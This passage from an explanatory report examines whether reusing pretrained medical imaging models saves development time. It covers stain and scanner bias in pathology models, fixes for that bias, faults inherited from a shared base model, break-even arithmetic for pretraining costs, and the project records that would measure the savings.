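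A review by researchers in Beijing reaches a similar conclusion, according to AlphaGalileo's *Medical imaging foundation models face the clinical reality test* (2026). It found that the evidence for medical imaging models still comes mostly from public benchmarks and old patient records. The researchers want studies that follow new patients and measure reporting time, repeat examinations and health outcomes. Such studies take as long as the patients' care, even if the model needs fewer training labels.

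### Faults that pass to every adapted model

Reuse also adds a check that a new model wouldn't need, because a pretrained network may have faults that its users didn't cause and can't easily see. The best-measured example comes from pathology. Laboratories stain tissue slightly differently, and scanners from different manufacturers record colours differently, so a network can learn to recognise the laboratory or the scanner along with the disease.

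In *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how such variation affects the classification of 14 diagnoses, which cover sarcomas (rare cancers of soft tissue and bone) and tumours that resemble them. They trained classifiers on features that six pathology foundation models extracted from 835 slides, all stained and scanned at one London hospital. They then tested the classifiers on 280 more slides from that hospital and 813 from 74 institutions. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the 14 diagnoses.

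| Model | Home hospital | Many hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| UNI-v2 | 93.9 | 84.2 |
| TITAN | 93.2 | 86.9 |
| Virchow | 92.1 | 85.9 |
| Path Foundation | 91.1 | 73.6 |
| CONCH-v1.5 | 91.1 | 73.7 |
| PRISM | 88.2 | 81.1 |
| ResNet-50, no pathology pretraining | 82.1 | 46.6 |

Every model lost accuracy, but the ResNet-50 lost far more than the others. Pathology pretraining therefore reduced the loss but did not eliminate it. A hospital that chose UNI-v2 based on its own test results would have missed that TITAN and Virchow worked better elsewhere.

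Adding 121 slides from other institutions to the training set significantly improved Path Foundation, UNI-v2, CONCH-v1.5 and the ResNet-50. Those slides came from the archives of a specialist hospital that already had tissue from all over the country. An ordinary hospital would have to request such slides, and reaching agreements with dozens of laboratories could easily take longer than labelling the slides.

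A change of scanner alone can make a classifier perform worse. Chai and colleagues had one set of slides scanned on three machines, trained a classifier on each version and tested all three on scans from one of the machines. CONCH-v1.5, Virchow, PRISM and the ResNet-50 did noticeably worse when the training and test scanners differed, while TITAN and UNI-v2 performed nearly as well as before. A hospital that replaces its scanner may therefore have to test its software again.

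Developers can also correct the pretrained network itself. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, did this for ten pathology models. They measured the results with a robustness index, which takes small patches of tissue and looks at which other patches have the most similar features:

RI = SO / (SO + OS)

SO counts similar pairs that show the same type of tissue but come from different medical centres, and OS counts those that show different types of tissue but come from the same centre. If SO is 30 and OS is 10, the index is 0.75. It would be 1 if OS were 0.

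The average index rose from 0.72 to 0.87. Before the correction, the features of one model, Phikon-v2, grouped by medical centre, with no relation to whether the tissue contained cancer. Afterwards, they grouped by whether cancer was present and had almost no relation to the centre, although none of the centres in this test had contributed to the correction. On average, the models also did slightly better on other tasks. But an older model, Phikon, reached only 0.63, so the method isn't enough for every model.

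*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) explains how such traces can mislead the models built on top. In a widely used public archive of cancer slides, each code for a slide's source corresponds to one combination of institution and cancer type. A classifier that recognises the source can therefore predict the cancer type without using the appearance of the cells, and it will fail on slides from anywhere else. The paper also notes that Filiot and colleagues had not published their training data, procedure or code by September 2026, so other teams couldn't check the correction or apply it to their own models.

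The paper's open method, SPECTRA, uses a public set of 91 slides showing the same tissues under 13 stains and seven scanners. LoRA training makes the features of the same spot more similar across two conditions and the features of different spots less similar. The index rose for all seven models tested, by 0.048 to 0.366, and most ended near 0.9. The researchers used the index to decide when to stop training, which may inflate these scores. However, every model also got better at matching the same spot across scanners when tested on scanner and stain combinations absent from training.

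Several models became worse calibrated after this treatment, meaning their stated probabilities matched the true rates less closely. This matters if a hospital orders further tests whenever the probability passes a threshold. A team that switches to the corrected network should therefore recheck its thresholds, even if accuracy has improved.

An adapted model can inherit biases about patients in the same way. The London retinal model, which had few people under 40 in its pretraining set, did worse on that age group than the Shanghai model. A clinic for young diabetics that adapted the London weights would start with this weakness.

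When many products share one network, a fault in it can affect all of them. Aidoc's two 2026 clearances cover 15 findings, and the FDA's summaries describe the modules as fine-tuned from a locked foundation model, meaning one whose weights don't change in use. No update can therefore introduce a new fault unnoticed, but a correction to the foundation model doesn't reach the products until the company fine-tunes and tests each one again. Aidoc could reuse the 2,541 labelled scans from its two studies for those tests, which would save much of the work, although a test set becomes less trustworthy each time developers use it to choose between versions.

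A single correction to a shared base can also help every product built on it, which is the argument for sharing one. The SPECTRA training ran for only a few hundred steps per model, far less work than having every hospital collect slides from dozens of others. Reuse may still add time overall, depending on whether somebody maintains the shared network and tells its users when it changes.

### When pretraining pays for itself

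Whoever pretrains a model spends money once and saves some on each later task. The number of tasks needed to recover the cost is:

N = C / (b − v)

C is the time pretraining takes, b is the time it saves per task, and v is the time per task spent on the extra checks that reuse requires. If v is larger than b, reuse never makes up for the time spent on pretraining.

Engelmann and Bernabeu estimated C for three retinal models, using the price of renting a machine with eight high-end graphics processors at about $30 an hour. RETFound took two weeks on such a machine:

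14 days × 24 hours × $30 = $10,080

DERETFound, a later model trained on fewer real photographs, cost about $14,670, mostly because its developers generated more than a million artificial ones. RETFound-Green trained for eight hours on one gaming graphics card. Its developers estimate the cost at $24.30, which they round up to "under $100".

RETFound-Green needed so little because it started from Meta's DINOv2 and made only a modest change to it. A frozen copy of the network processes a clean retinal photograph, while a second copy gets a damaged version and learns to produce the same features. The estimate leaves out what Meta spent on DINOv2. RETFound also began with weights that others had trained, so its $10,080 figure leaves out the cost of that earlier training.

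RETFound-Green seems to be at least as useful as the more expensive DERETFound and RETFound. Across six datasets, it had 36 statistically significant wins with frozen features, compared with 11 for DERETFound and 7 for RETFound. Engelmann and Bernabeu counted wins by drawing repeated samples from the same test patients, which can make small differences look certain, so the exact totals mean little. But RETFound-Green's frozen features also did about as well as RETFound with every weight fine-tuned. It processes 16 images a second on an ordinary workstation, while the others process 6, and a clinic saves that time for as long as it uses the model.

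Suppose pretraining saves 20 hours of expert labelling per task, at $50 an hour, and adds no checks. The saving is $1,000 per task, so RETFound pays for itself on the 11th task and RETFound-Green on the first. If extra checks cost $600 per task, the saving falls to $400 and RETFound pays for itself on the 26th task. If pretraining saves only two hours of labelling and adds no checks, the saving is $100 and RETFound pays for itself on the 101st.

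The saving from retinal pretraining, b, depends on which model a clinic would otherwise use. Clinics can download general image models for free, and these did about as well as RETFound or better on visible eye diseases. For those diseases, b is close to zero, and no number of tasks will make up for the effort of pretraining. For predicting stroke from a retinal photograph, where retinal pretraining did help, b could be large.

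Engelmann and Bernabeu's figures also cover only the final training run. Suppose three people spend six months on the project and cost $150,000 in total. Including their pay, RETFound would cost $160,080 and RETFound-Green $150,024, so recovering the cost at $1,000 per task would take 161 and 151 tasks respectively. Cutting the computing by a factor of 400 would reduce the number of tasks by only 6%, because computing is a small part of the total cost. Faster labelling may barely shorten a project for the same reason, if labelling takes up only a small part of the schedule.

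Cheaper computing still matters to those who otherwise couldn't pretrain at all. At Engelmann and Bernabeu's prices, each retinal model that Zhou and colleagues pretrained would have cost about $5,800, because it took four of the same kind of processor about 16 days. A small research group may not have that much to spend on an experiment, but it may well own a gaming computer.

On the breakfast tray task, the Toyota team's pretraining saved just under ten hours of recording. If every task saved that much, a developer would need about 170 tasks to offset 1,700 hours of demonstrations, or about 56 to offset the 545 hours that the team recorded itself. A robotics company might have that many tasks, but a factory with only three would not save enough time to offset the recording.

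For those who download free weights, as hospitals and small companies usually do, C is almost zero, and reuse gives a net saving on the first task if it saves more than the extra checks require. Reuse can therefore benefit nearly everyone who adapts a model, even if the group that built it never recovers what it spent.

### The records that would settle the question

Developers already have most of the information needed to measure the time that reuse saves. For each project, they would record:

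- the dates on which each stage started and finished, from the first request for data to the first patient or customer served
- the days spent waiting for approval, data or another department, separately from the days spent working
- the hours that experts spent on labels, prompts, corrections and checks, and the number of labels in the training, validation and test sets
- the computing bill, including failed runs
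- the name and version of any pretrained weights, and the checks that they made necessary
- every later repair, retest and withdrawal

The records also have to include abandoned projects. If reuse makes it easy to start projects that never reach a clinic, a study of finished products alone will make reuse look faster than it is.

A group of hospitals with many planned projects could test whether pretrained weights shorten development by assigning the projects at random. Half the teams would start from shared pretrained weights, and half would build a tuned model from the task's own data. Both would have to meet the same accuracy standard before release. Comparing old projects with new ones would be quicker but unreliable, because teams gain experience and software improves over time.

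Detecting a smaller saving requires more projects. If projects typically take 12 months, with a standard deviation of about 4 months, around 15 in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 7.7 months. Detecting a saving of one month would take around 250 in each group, more than most health systems could manage. They could pool their records, but they would have to agree on what counts as the start and end of each stage.

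A company could test its own claims much sooner. Aidoc has built products for single findings and for many at once, some of them before it had a foundation model. For each product, it could publish the dates when labelling began, training ended, the validation study finished and the first hospital started using it. Outsiders could then see which stages went from years to weeks and which still take as long as before.
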